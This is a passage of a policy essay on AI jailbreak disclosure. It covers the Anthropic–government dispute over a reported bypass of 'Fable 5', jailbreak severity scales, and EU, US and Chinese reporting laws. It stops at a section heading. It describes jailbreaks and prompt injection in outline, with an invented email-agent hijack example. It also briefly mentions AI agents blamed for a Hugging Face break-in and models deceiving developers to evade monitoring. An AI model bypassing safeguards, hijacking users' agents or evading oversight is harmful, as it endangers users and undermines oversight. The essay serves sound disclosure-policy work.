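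Anthropic called the bypass narrow. It later tested weaker models and found that many of them, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Anthropic's first statement had not mentioned that in one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

These results support Anthropic, but the company ran the tests itself, and they show only that Amazon's examples were easy. The same approach might have got more out of Fable 5 on harder code, and officials apparently believed it would. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* describes the bypass as giving access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. The government ran its own tests, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*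 (2026), but the officials quoted there give no results.

Nolan also relays a report by the news site Semafor that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Evidence of such use would have justified moving quickly, but Semafor could not establish what the suspicion was based on, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it.

The two sides also disagree about how Anthropic responded. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that it reluctantly imposed the controls after Amodei refused (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). Someone familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a fix or a pause would have prevented the controls. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business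 that the first call contained no details, only a demand to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

Both accounts could be largely true. Anthropic evidently did not withdraw the model when officials asked, and Amodei argued that the bypass was minor. But agreeing on a fix took more than two weeks, so nobody could have produced one in 90 minutes. Anthropic may therefore have declined to withdraw the model that quickly without refusing to repair it.

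Everyone rating the finding had a stake in it. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models and, according to GeekWire, had invested $13 billion in the company, but it also develops competing models. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military uses of its models, and the National Security Agency (NSA) had been pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. CyberScoop quotes Senator Mark Warner doubting that security was the real motive. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and needed its best model on the market.

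Moussouris's company advises organisations on handling vulnerabilities, and Anthropic chose her as a reader. But she also sits on an advisory committee of the department that issued the order, and Willison (2026) reproduces a report that Anthropic was not paying her. Asking her may still have made matters worse. Kahn relays an official's complaint that the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat".

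### What the fix achieved

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. CAISI and the NSA judged its first changes inadequate, an official told Axios, and Anthropic kept working until the agencies were satisfied. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true if the old safeguards were good overall but had this gap.

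The new classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris complained that she had predicted exactly this damage.

According to Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 can find the flaws in Amazon's report and produce the same demonstration, so for those examples the classifier keeps very little from an attacker. The classifier is justified mainly if the technique could have unlocked a capability that only Fable 5 has, which Anthropic says it did not.

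### A scale for rating jailbreaks

The scale for grading jailbreaks that Anthropic drafted in July, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the partners working on it. Scorers add up points for four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available
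- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill someone needs to turn the technique into an attack
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can obtain the technique

The total sets a minimum level, which scorers can raise, for instance if no quick fix exists. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated level 0.

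Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a famous flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. Every scanner now detects the flaw, so a jailbreak that produced the same answer today would score zero.

The ratings in this table are inferences from what each side said about Amazon's finding, not published scores.

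| Criterion | Anthropic's case | Its critics' case |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, because weaker models gave the same results | High, because the bypass opened the abilities of Mythos 5 |
| Breadth | Low, because it helped only with finding and repairing flaws | High, because it could work on any code |
| Ease of weaponisation | Low, because people had to do several steps by hand | High, because rewording a request takes little skill |
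| Discoverability | Low, because the report was confidential | High, because anyone might think of it |
| Overall level | 0 | High or critical |

The critics have the better case on discoverability. Anthropic's draft gives the maximum score to a technique so easy to find that it is effectively public, and Fox Business reports that five other companies also found a workaround. Moussouris's description supports Anthropic on ease of weaponisation. Neither extreme fits well on breadth, because the technique worked on several flaws but nobody has shown that it helped with other tasks, such as writing malicious software.

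Under Anthropic's rule, though, the overall level depends on capability gain. That makes the dispute easier to resolve, because someone could run the technique on code hard enough to separate Fable 5 from weaker models and compare the results. But a maker that picks easy examples will get a zero, so an independent body should choose the test. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agrees with Anthropic that the bypass was minor but notes that the company is trying to write rules for the whole industry.

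The Frontier Model Forum has since released the latest version of the idea, its own Jailbreak Rating Framework 1.0. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four very similar criteria, each scored from 0 to 3. For capability gain, 0 means that the jailbroken model offers nothing beyond existing tools, and 3 means that it performs much like a model with no safeguards. Officials and Anthropic would therefore still be at opposite ends of this scale. The forum sensibly warns that a score of 0 does not mean that a jailbreak is harmless or that a company can ignore it.

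Nobody appears to have adopted the framework yet. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then. Several leading developers belong to the forum, so its framework is more likely to become a common standard than one company's draft. But a shared scale would have helped in June only if the Commerce Department had also agreed to use it.

### What Anthropic promised the government

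When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic promised to give the US government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release. The next dispute could then arise before any customer depends on the model. Anthropic also promised staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a voluntary industry standard.

Anthropic has promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks discovered after release and to share its new safeguards for independent testing. It will also let officials see its reports on attackers before it publishes them, and take part in a new federal vulnerability clearinghouse. The government may therefore hear about a serious jailbreak that someone reports to Anthropic. Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are significant, and it has not said in its published commitment whether it will consult or name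 the finder.

Anthropic said that, alongside its cyber jailbreak programme, it was creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. That is a useful change, but the commitments are voluntary and the company made them under pressure.

By October Anthropic was relaxing its restrictions for defenders it had vetted. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes three tiers of access. In the lowest tier, the classifiers blocked 46 of 50 attempts at some point during a test of multistage cyber operations with Claude Opus 5.5, and in the middle tier they blocked none. The US government helps review applicants for the highest tier. Individual researchers can join only the lowest tier, and they need a record of reporting vulnerabilities. So the scheme addresses part of Moussouris's complaint but does little for newcomers.

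### Telling a government is not a neutral act

In the earlier worked example, one reason to publish a flaw with no fix was to get the product withdrawn quickly. Amazon's report led to a withdrawal in about a day without any publication. Pliny had made a public claim, but Anthropic denied it and the models stayed online. Who reports a flaw, and to whom, can matter more than whether the report is public.

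The withdrawal also had harmful effects that the worked example leaves out. Defenders lost a tool they were using to find flaws, and customers lost a model they had paid for. The method also became public. By 15 June Moussouris had described it in her defence of Anthropic, and it was in the headlines. It might have scored low on discoverability while the report was private, but it now deserved the highest score, although no attacker had leaked it and Amazon had not published it.

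The people who assessed the finding were partly judging different things. Officials worried about what the underlying model could do, and one told Axios that other companies' models posed no comparable threat because they did not surpass Mythos. Anthropic looked at what the technique had produced, and Moussouris considered how useful the same work was to defenders. A finder can reduce this confusion by reporting how weaker models perform on the same task and how the strongest available model performs on a harder one.

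One case is not enough to judge how often a government would react like this. This case was unusual because the finder could reach a Treasury Secretary and the company had such a bad relationship with the administration. A graduate student who sent the same report to an agency might have received only an automatic reply. It is also impossible to know whether the controls prevented an attack that would have happened if Fable 5 had stayed online.

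The effect on future disclosure is uncertain too. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. Anthropic responded by promising to share more, but a company that has not yet had a dispute with the government might share less. The researcher whose jailbreak works on three companies' models should therefore send it to all three before she approaches an agency, unless someone is already in danger. She should also ask the agency what it would do with the report before she hands it over.

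## Who is required by law to report an AI flaw?

No law required Amazon to tell the US government about the bypass its researchers had found in Fable 5, and probably none required Anthropic to report it either. California's law on frontier models was in force by then, but it requires reports only of a short list of serious incidents, which does not include the bypass.

Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026) point out in *Get Ready* that, until recently, companies also shared information about software vulnerabilities mostly by choice. The European Union and two American states have since passed laws that require some reports, and China has required them since 2021.

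### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that connect to a device or network. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability in these products that attackers are actively exploiting, and any severe security incident. This applies even to products already on the market, but most of the Act's other rules start on 11 December 2027 (Jones Day, 2026). NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* page confirms that the reporting duties have begun. They fall only on manufacturers, although the page refers to "all entities".

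Under the official text on EUR-Lex, a vulnerability is actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. A researcher's own demonstration therefore does not trigger the reporting deadline, but her report can if it includes evidence that criminals are using the flaw.

| | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
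|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available | Within a month of the fuller notification |

The manufacturer files each report once, on a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report goes to ENISA and to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), which normally passes it to its counterparts wherever the product is on sale. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, the national team may delay passing it on in exceptional circumstances. The Act gives coordinated disclosure as one possible reason, so an embargo between governments is sometimes possible.

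The manufacturer must also warn affected users and tell them how to protect themselves. If the manufacturer is too slow, the national team can warn them instead. From December 2027, manufacturers will also have to publish information about the vulnerabilities they have fixed. They may wait until users have had a chance to install the patch if publishing sooner would do more harm than good.

A manufacturer that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Small companies cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline, and foundations and similar bodies that support open-source projects cannot be fined at all.

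The Commission has also published guidance, summarised by Addleshaw Goddard, on less obvious cases. A manufacturer must keep reporting exploited vulnerabilities after it stops supporting a product. It need not report exploitation it knew about before 11 September. If many products share a flawed component, a manufacturer has to report only if attackers have exploited the flaw in its own product.

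### Does that Act cover hosted AI?

Whether the Act applies depends partly on how people reach the model. Under the Commission's guidance, software that runs remotely and that the user only accesses is not a product with digital elements, so the Act usually doesn't cover a chatbot used in a web browser. It does cover apps installed on a phone and browser extensions.

An installed app can also bring the maker's servers within the Act. The Act covers remote processing that the manufacturer designed, or took responsibility for, if the product could not perform one of its functions without it. One example in the official text is a mobile app that needs a database provided by the same manufacturer. A chatbot app cannot answer questions without its model, so a model that a company hosts for its own app seems to be covered. The same model does not seem to be covered if the company offers it only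 through a website.

A small company that builds an app on another company's hosted model is responsible for the app. It did not design the model, so the model probably does not count as part of its product.

The Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness that "can be exploited by a cyber threat". Prompt injection clearly fits this definition, because the attacker makes the product act against its user. It is less clear whether a jailbreak does. A regulator could argue that a criminal who jailbreaks a model has exploited a weakness in the maker's system without permission. The maker could reply that the Act protects the security of products, and that the jailbreak affected nobody's data or software. The guidance is not binding, so a court may have to decide.

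Another EU law, the NIS2 Directive, may apply to hosted services. It requires medium-sized and large cloud providers to report significant incidents to national authorities, again with an early warning within 24 hours. Some companies with a hosted model may not count as cloud providers.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires some companies to report a "serious incident". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the definition. An AI system's failure counts if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

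- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A dangerous flaw that has not yet had any of these results is not a serious incident.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These companies must report serious incidents and possible remedies to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, "without undue delay", but they do not have to tell the public. They have had this duty since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

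The Act sets no specific deadline for these reports, but a voluntary code of practice does. Companies that have signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agree to send a first report within 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other cases.

The code also comes closest to covering an unused jailbreak. Signatories give the AI Office a report on each model's risks, and they must update it if something seriously weakens their case that those risks are acceptable. A universal jailbreak that defeated a model's main safeguards could do that. But the company would make that judgement itself, and signing the code is voluntary.

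Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to the authorities in the country where the incident happened. The deadline is normally 15 days, but it is 10 days for a death and 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Member states set the penalties, but the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover for a provider that has no reporting procedure.

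Longpre and colleagues cite Article 73 of the AI Act as a sign that governments are beginning to require incident reports, but it has practically nothing to apply to until the Act's rules for high-risk AI take effect. The EU postponed those rules this summer. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) says the amendment was published on 24 July and took effect three days later. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that forms part of products with their own EU safety rules.

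From 2 December 2026, the same amendments ban companies from marketing an AI system that foreseeably and repeatedly produces sexual images of children, or intimate images of real people without their consent, if it lacks reasonable safeguards. According to the introduction to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), when someone reports a jailbreak, or a way around those safeguards, the provider should take reasonable corrective measures. This does not require anyone to report the jailbreak to an authority, but a company that ignored a report of one could have trouble showing that its safeguards were adequate.

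### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

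Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- someone tampers with, steals or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

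A catastrophic risk means, roughly, that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

The public learns little about individual incidents because the reports are exempt from California's public-records law, and from 2027 the emergency office will publish only an anonymous annual summary. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office, but they do not have to. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller developers have the same duty to report, but the law sets no fine for them.

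From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report a critical safety incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The office will publish annual reports, but developers will not have to announce each incident.

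The version New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was broader. It covered a critical failure of a model's technical controls if the failure provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A universal jailbreak that produced working instructions for a biological weapon might well have qualified before anyone was hurt. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law, including its list of incidents, much closer to California's, so an unused jailbreak is now unlikely to count.

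### The federal clearinghouse

The US government imposes no general duty on AI companies to report flaws. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (Pompilio, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*). Section 2 creates a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

The Treasury leads the clearinghouse, with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). According to Alston & Bird, it is meant to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities to avoid duplicate work, to confirm those found, and to decide which patches to prepare and distribute first. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily. No event obliges them to report, and they face no deadline or fine. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) call the details sparse and suggest that participants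 may use AI tools to look for flaws in infrastructure.

The clearinghouse therefore seems to be mainly for flaws that AI finds in ordinary software, and it may not be the right place to report flaws in AI models. Anthropic promised to join it and to notify officials of significant jailbreaks, but did not say it would send those notices through the clearinghouse.

### China's 2021 rules

China's rules on vulnerabilities in network products, which took effect on 1 September 2021, differ from the Western laws in two ways. A maker must report a vulnerability to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it, whether or not anyone has exploited it. The rules also restrict what finders may publish.

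A finder in China generally may not publish a vulnerability before the maker has a fix. If she thinks earlier publication is necessary, she must assess this with the maker and report to the industry and public security ministries, which then decide. When she publishes, she must also provide a fix or other precautions. She may not release tools made to exploit the vulnerability or exaggerate the danger. During major national events, she needs the public security ministry's consent to publish.

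She also may not share information about an unpublished vulnerability with any foreign organisation or person except the product's maker. She could write to an American company about a flaw in its product, but she could not ask CERT/CC to coordinate the case. The rules encourage finders to report to the ministry but do not require it.

China's Cybersecurity Law allows fines for makers that fail to report flaws and for finders who publish them unlawfully. In 2021, makers faced fines of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan if they refused to correct the failure or if the failure caused harm. Amendments in force since January 2026 allow heavier penalties. The government can also apply pressure without a fine. In December 2021, the industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months after one of the company's engineers reported Log4Shell to the software's maintainers and the company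 did not promptly tell the ministry.

The rules do not mention AI. They cover hardware and software, so they almost certainly include an AI agent that people install and the code around a model. It is less clear how they apply to a hosted model, because the two-day duty applies to product providers, while a company that runs an online service has to check for vulnerabilities and repair them. The restriction on finders may be stricter for hosted models, because finders cannot publish details of vulnerabilities in systems that network operators are using, and this ban has no stated exception for flaws the operator has fixed.

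It is also unclear whether a jailbreak is a "security vulnerability" under these rules. But China's separate 2023 rules for generative AI services offered to the public require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. If someone told a Chinese company about a jailbreak and attached the forbidden answers, the company might have to report it under the 2023 rules.

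### An exploited bug and an unused jailbreak

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that people install on their computers to manage email. The agent relies on a leading model hosted by another company. A bug in the agent lets a malicious web page take control of it, and criminals have used the bug to copy several hundred customers' mail. The table compares this case with the researcher's universal jailbreak, which works on hosted models but which nobody is known to have misused, assuming that both the agent and the models are available in all these places.

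| Rules | Exploited bug in the email agent | Unused universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | The agent's maker sends an early warning within 24 hours and tells affected users | No duty to report |
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | The model's provider reports if the theft counts as a serious incident involving its model | No duty in the Act; the code may call for an updated risk report |
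| AI Act, high-risk systems | No duty, because managing email is not a high-risk use | No duty |
| California's SB 53 | No duty | No duty |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | No duty | No duty |
| US clearinghouse | Voluntary | Voluntary, if it accepts jailbreaks |
| China's 2021 rules | The maker reports within two days, and finders wait for a fix | Unclear for the maker; a finder who publishes details takes a legal risk |

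The theft of private mail could be a serious incident under the AI Act, because data-protection law protects a fundamental right. But the model's provider might never hear of it, since the bug is in another company's agent. The agent's maker would probably also have to report the theft to a data-protection authority within 72 hours under the EU's general privacy law, which covers breaches of personal data whether or not AI is involved.

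Small changes in the facts would change the reporting duties. If the agent ran only in a web browser, the Cyber Resilience Act would probably not apply. If no criminal had used the bug, the maker would not have to report it to a European authority, but it would still have to tell the Chinese ministry within two days.

Some places also require a report once someone uses the jailbreak to do harm. If a poisoner got instructions from the model and killed one person, the provider would probably have to report a serious incident under the AI Act, because the model had contributed indirectly to a death. California's law would not require a report, since nobody had accessed or altered the weights, the developer had not lost control of the model and one death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe.

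### Do the laws bind makers, cover incidents and avoid publicity?

European and American reporting laws mostly bind makers rather than finders, apply to incidents rather than mere flaws, and require notice to the authorities rather than publication. Each of these rules has exceptions.

China's rules are the clearest exception on finders, although they mostly require finders to stay silent rather than to report. The Cyber Resilience Act will also require some companies to report flaws in products they did not make. From December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component of its product must tell whoever makes or maintains the component and share any fix it has written. Importers and distributors must tell the manufacturer about vulnerabilities they learn of. An AI company that found a flaw in open-source code inside its own desktop app would then be legally required to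 tell the maintainers, whereas today it mostly follows its own policy. Under the guidance, it should use the maintainers' established reporting process, partly to avoid premature publication.

Those duties to tell other companies and China's two-day rule cover flaws even when there has been no attack. The Cyber Resilience Act's 24-hour rule applies only when there is evidence that someone has exploited the vulnerability. California's rule on deceptive models applies even if no one has been hurt, but only if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it. None of these rules clearly requires a company to tell a Western government about a jailbreak that only researchers have used.

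No law covered here requires a company to announce an unfixed vulnerability to the public. The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest because it requires manufacturers to warn users, and a warning to all users of a popular app is public in practice, so attackers can read it too. The manufacturer has to tell users enough to protect themselves but does not have to explain how the attack works.

Outside China, the researcher with the three-company jailbreak therefore has no general legal duty to tell anyone. If it affects a product covered by the Cyber Resilience Act, she may report it to ENISA or a national team. The recipient must keep her information confidential. The report cannot by itself increase her liability, but it does not protect her from prosecution for how she found the flaw. If attackers are already using the jailbreak, the national team must promptly inform the manufacturer. The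 Act does not require this for a flaw that nobody has exploited, so she should still write to all three companies herself.

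## Should disclosure be a legal duty?

The researcher can write to all three companies about her jailbreak, but in most places the companies don't have to reply, warn each other or tell a government. Outside China, she doesn't have to keep the details private while she waits. Lawmakers could impose each of these duties separately, and the case is much stronger for some than for others.

### Should makers have to accept and answer reports?

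Under current professional norms, many people who find AI vulnerabilities have nowhere to report them. More than a third of the AI companies that Piao and colleagues examined had no reporting channel, and some that do have one require a nondisclosure agreement that can keep a finding secret permanently. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that companies also have a legal reason not to answer reports.

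The legal argument comes from *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024). Tort law lets people sue for compensation when someone's carelessness harms them. A US court can find a company negligent if it failed to take reasonable care, but usually not if a criminal misused its product in a way the company could not have foreseen. A company might avoid investigating or documenting its model's risks, because a record that it knew of them could help a victim prove negligence. A letter telling the company about a jailbreak is such a record.

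Van der Merwe and colleagues were writing about a company's own research. Their point applies less well to outsiders' letters, because the finder keeps a copy and the company can't erase the record by ignoring it. Courts also treat a failure to follow industry custom as strong evidence of negligence, so ignoring reports becomes riskier as more companies answer them. Nobody has shown that a company ignored a jailbreak report for this reason, but developers do care about liability. In April 2026 OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, and Anthropic lobbied against it. OpenAI later backed away from the bill.

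Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest three remedies. Legislators could require companies to investigate and document risks, or make this count as evidence of care. They could also impose strict liability for some risks, so that a company pays for the harm however careful it was.

An example with invented numbers shows how these remedies might affect a company that receives a jailbreak report. Suppose the unfixed jailbreak has a 1 per cent chance of contributing to $100 million of harm. A fix costs $300,000 and cuts the chance to 0.2 per cent, which prevents $800,000 of expected harm. The company's own costs depend on how likely a court is to make it pay.

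| Rule | Chance of paying for harm if it ignores the report | Expected cost of ignoring | Chance of paying for harm if it fixes the flaw | Expected cost of fixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | 10% | $100,000 | 20% | $340,000 |
| Good handling counts as evidence of care | 10% | $100,000 | 5% | $310,000 |
| Ignoring a report breaks a legal duty | 90% | $900,000 | 20% | $340,000 |
| Strict liability | 100% | $1,000,000 | 100% | $500,000 |

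Rewarding good records changes little here, because the company still saves money by ignoring the report. The last two rules work because they make ignoring it expensive, but they rely on victims being able to prove that the model contributed to the harm, which van der Merwe and colleagues expect to be difficult. If only one victim in five could prove it, ignoring the report would again be cheaper than fixing the flaw. It would cost $180,000 rather than $308,000 under the legal duty, and $200,000 rather than $340,000 under strict liability.

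A regulator can fine a company for leaving a report unanswered even if nobody has been hurt. That is a good reason to impose the duty directly instead of relying on lawsuits. A legal minimum might also reassure company lawyers. Corporate Compliance Insights warns that plaintiffs may use a company's ambitious AI policies as the standard it failed to meet, but says that evidence that it complied with regulations may help its defence.

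The duty should set a deadline for responding to a report rather than for completely fixing the flaw, because some flaws have no complete fix. CyberScoop reports that when US and British government researchers found a particularly severe universal jailbreak in Claude, Anthropic rebuilt its whole system of safeguards instead of patching the flaw. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, argues that no model learns to separate acceptable from forbidden requests perfectly, though better defences can make attacks much harder. Anthropic reported in January that 1,700 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak against one of its defences, though testers found narrower ones.

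A workable law would require companies to publish an address for reports, acknowledge each report within days, and state in writing by a fixed date what they will do. It could also make NDAs unenforceable where they go beyond the narrower terms that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose, so that a finder could always warn a government or another affected maker. The main burden would be the volume of reports, now that many people find the same flaw using AI tools. Legislators could limit the duty to larger companies and let them send one answer to a group of duplicate reports.

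A milder option, from the proposal that Johnson summarises, is for governments buying software to favour AI systems that outsiders have evaluated. This would influence companies that want government contracts, but a company that sells only to consumers could ignore it.

### Should makers have to tell the authorities?

Governments know much less than developers about how the newest models fail. The research group LawAI argues that mandatory reports of serious incidents would narrow this gap and help settle disagreements about the risks. It lists Illinois's SB 315 alongside the California and New York reporting laws, but finds it far from clear that existing laws required a report of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI attributed that break-in to its own agents. Laws that may not cover an actual break-in are unlikely to cover a jailbreak that nobody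 has misused.

CNAS wants a standing process to replace the improvised response to Fable 5. CAISI and the NSA would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them and test them on other companies' models. They would consider how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on, whether it works in long agentic tasks, how many people could obtain it and how dangerous the answers are. The response could include patching the model, withdrawing it or strengthening the systems that attackers would probably target. CNAS doesn't specify whether makers would have to report. But it would let the agencies authorise public disclosure, and the NSA has an interest in keeping some flaws secret because it also breaks into foreign computers.

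Security specialists made a similar objection to the draft Cyber Resilience Act in an open letter in October 2023. SC Media's *EU urged to reconsider Cyber Resilience Act’s breach reporting within 24 hours* reports 56 signatories, including the internet pioneer Vint Cerf. In the letter, which appears in full in R Street's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023), they warned that dozens of agencies would share a live database of unfixed flaws, which governments could use for surveillance and thieves could steal. They argued that a skilled person could work out a flaw just from learning that it existed, even without technical details. They also said companies might become less willing to hear from researchers if each report led to many government notifications.

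The signatories asked the EU to remove the reporting rule or make four changes:

- ban agencies from using or sharing the reports for intelligence, surveillance or attack
- require a report only within 72 hours after a fix or other protection becomes public
- exempt flaws that only good-faith researchers have exploited
- use the international disclosure standard, ISO/IEC 29147, as the baseline

DOT Europe, an industry group, had also expressed concern a week earlier in its *Statement on Vulnerability Reporting Provisions in the Cyber Resilience Act* (2023). A comment in Vigilance Security Magazine's *EU’s new vulnerability disclosure rules receives mixed reactions from security experts* supported the rule, predicting that it would help organisations prevent and respond to attacks.

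EU legislators kept the 24-hour deadline, so authorities can still hear of a flaw before it has a fix. But the final Act meets part of the third demand, because a researcher's own test does not trigger a report. National teams can sometimes delay passing reports on, and the rule covers only flaws that attackers are already using. *Dragon tails* (Scott, Brackett and colleagues, 2022) considers reports of these flaws less dangerous than reports of unused ones, because at least some attackers already have what they need. Other attackers may still learn something from a leaked report.

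### What happened after China's 2021 rules?

China's rules are a better test of these fears, because companies must report even flaws that nobody has exploited. In *Sleight of hand*, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) found that the industry ministry shares these reports with the public security ministry and the national emergency response centre. That centre's partners include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, and a contractor for the Chinese military. In an interview with The Record, Cary compared this to making American companies report to CISA and then having the CIA and NSA work with CISA on its database.

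Chinese intelligence can therefore get the reports, but there is less evidence that it has used them for attacks. In 2022 Microsoft wrote that Chinese groups' growing use of zero-days "likely" reflected the first full year of the rules. Risky Biz News noted that Microsoft had listed five flaws as possible examples, but that there was no solid evidence yet. One of the five, in SolarWinds' Serv-U software, became public in July 2021, before the rules took effect. The Record's *Microsoft accuses China of abusing vulnerability disclosure requirements* adds that a US government review board found no evidence that China had exploited its early knowledge of Log4Shell.

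Chinese intelligence has other sources of software flaws. The Ministry of State Security runs a separate database with 151 partner companies, which their membership terms require to supply a combined total of at least 1,955 flaws a year. A rise in Chinese zero-day attacks could therefore come from that programme or from the attackers' own research.

The effect on reports to foreign makers is also uncertain. Scott and colleagues examined whom Apple, Microsoft, Red Hat, VMware and F5 had credited for finding flaws, and looked for changes when a draft of the rules first circulated (July 2020), when China published the rules (July 2021) and when they took effect (September 2021). Only Microsoft's data showed a clear drop at one of those dates. Its monthly credits to Chinese organisations fell from 59 to 11 between June and July 2020, and stayed about 61 per cent below what a statistical model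 predicted.

Almost all of that drop came from one company, Qihoo 360, which the United States had put on a trade blacklist in June 2020. Credits without a named country rose by a similar amount, so some researchers may have kept reporting flaws without being named. Scott and colleagues think the blacklist explains the drop better than the Chinese rules do. Their data cover less than a year after the rules took effect, so they could have missed a slower decline.

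Cary and Del Rosso found a much larger change in what China publishes. One public database listed a few hundred flaws a year in industrial control systems between 2018 and 2020, but only ten in 2022. They suspect that the makers of these systems were not receiving the reports. If the makers had received them and shipped fixes, the flaws should eventually have appeared in the database.

This evidence justifies caution about governments collecting flaws, but it doesn't show that every reporting duty leads to attacks. For AI, the risk depends largely on the kind of flaw. An intelligence agency could use a secret prompt injection to read people's mail. A jailbreak is less useful to it, because a state can run an open-weight model without safeguards or train its own. The greater danger with jailbreaks is that a collection of them leaks to criminals who can't do either.

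A sensible law would require prompt reports of actual misuse. It could also require makers to tell a civilian agency about serious universal jailbreaks, including the test results but not the working prompts. Reports of prompt injections that nobody has exploited could wait until there is a fix. The law would need to ban the agency from using the reports for attacks, as the European letter proposed. Existing US policy does not clearly do this. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, officials decide whether to keep a flaw the government has found secret or tell the product's maker. But Scott and colleagues note that public documents don't explain how the government handles flaws it learns of through information sharing.

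Disclosure duties in different countries may also conflict. Linklaters, a law firm, warns that multinational companies will struggle to satisfy both China's two-day rule and US export controls on cybersecurity information. If every large country demanded early reports, a company would have to give details of the same unfixed flaw to rival intelligence services.

### Should makers have to warn others?

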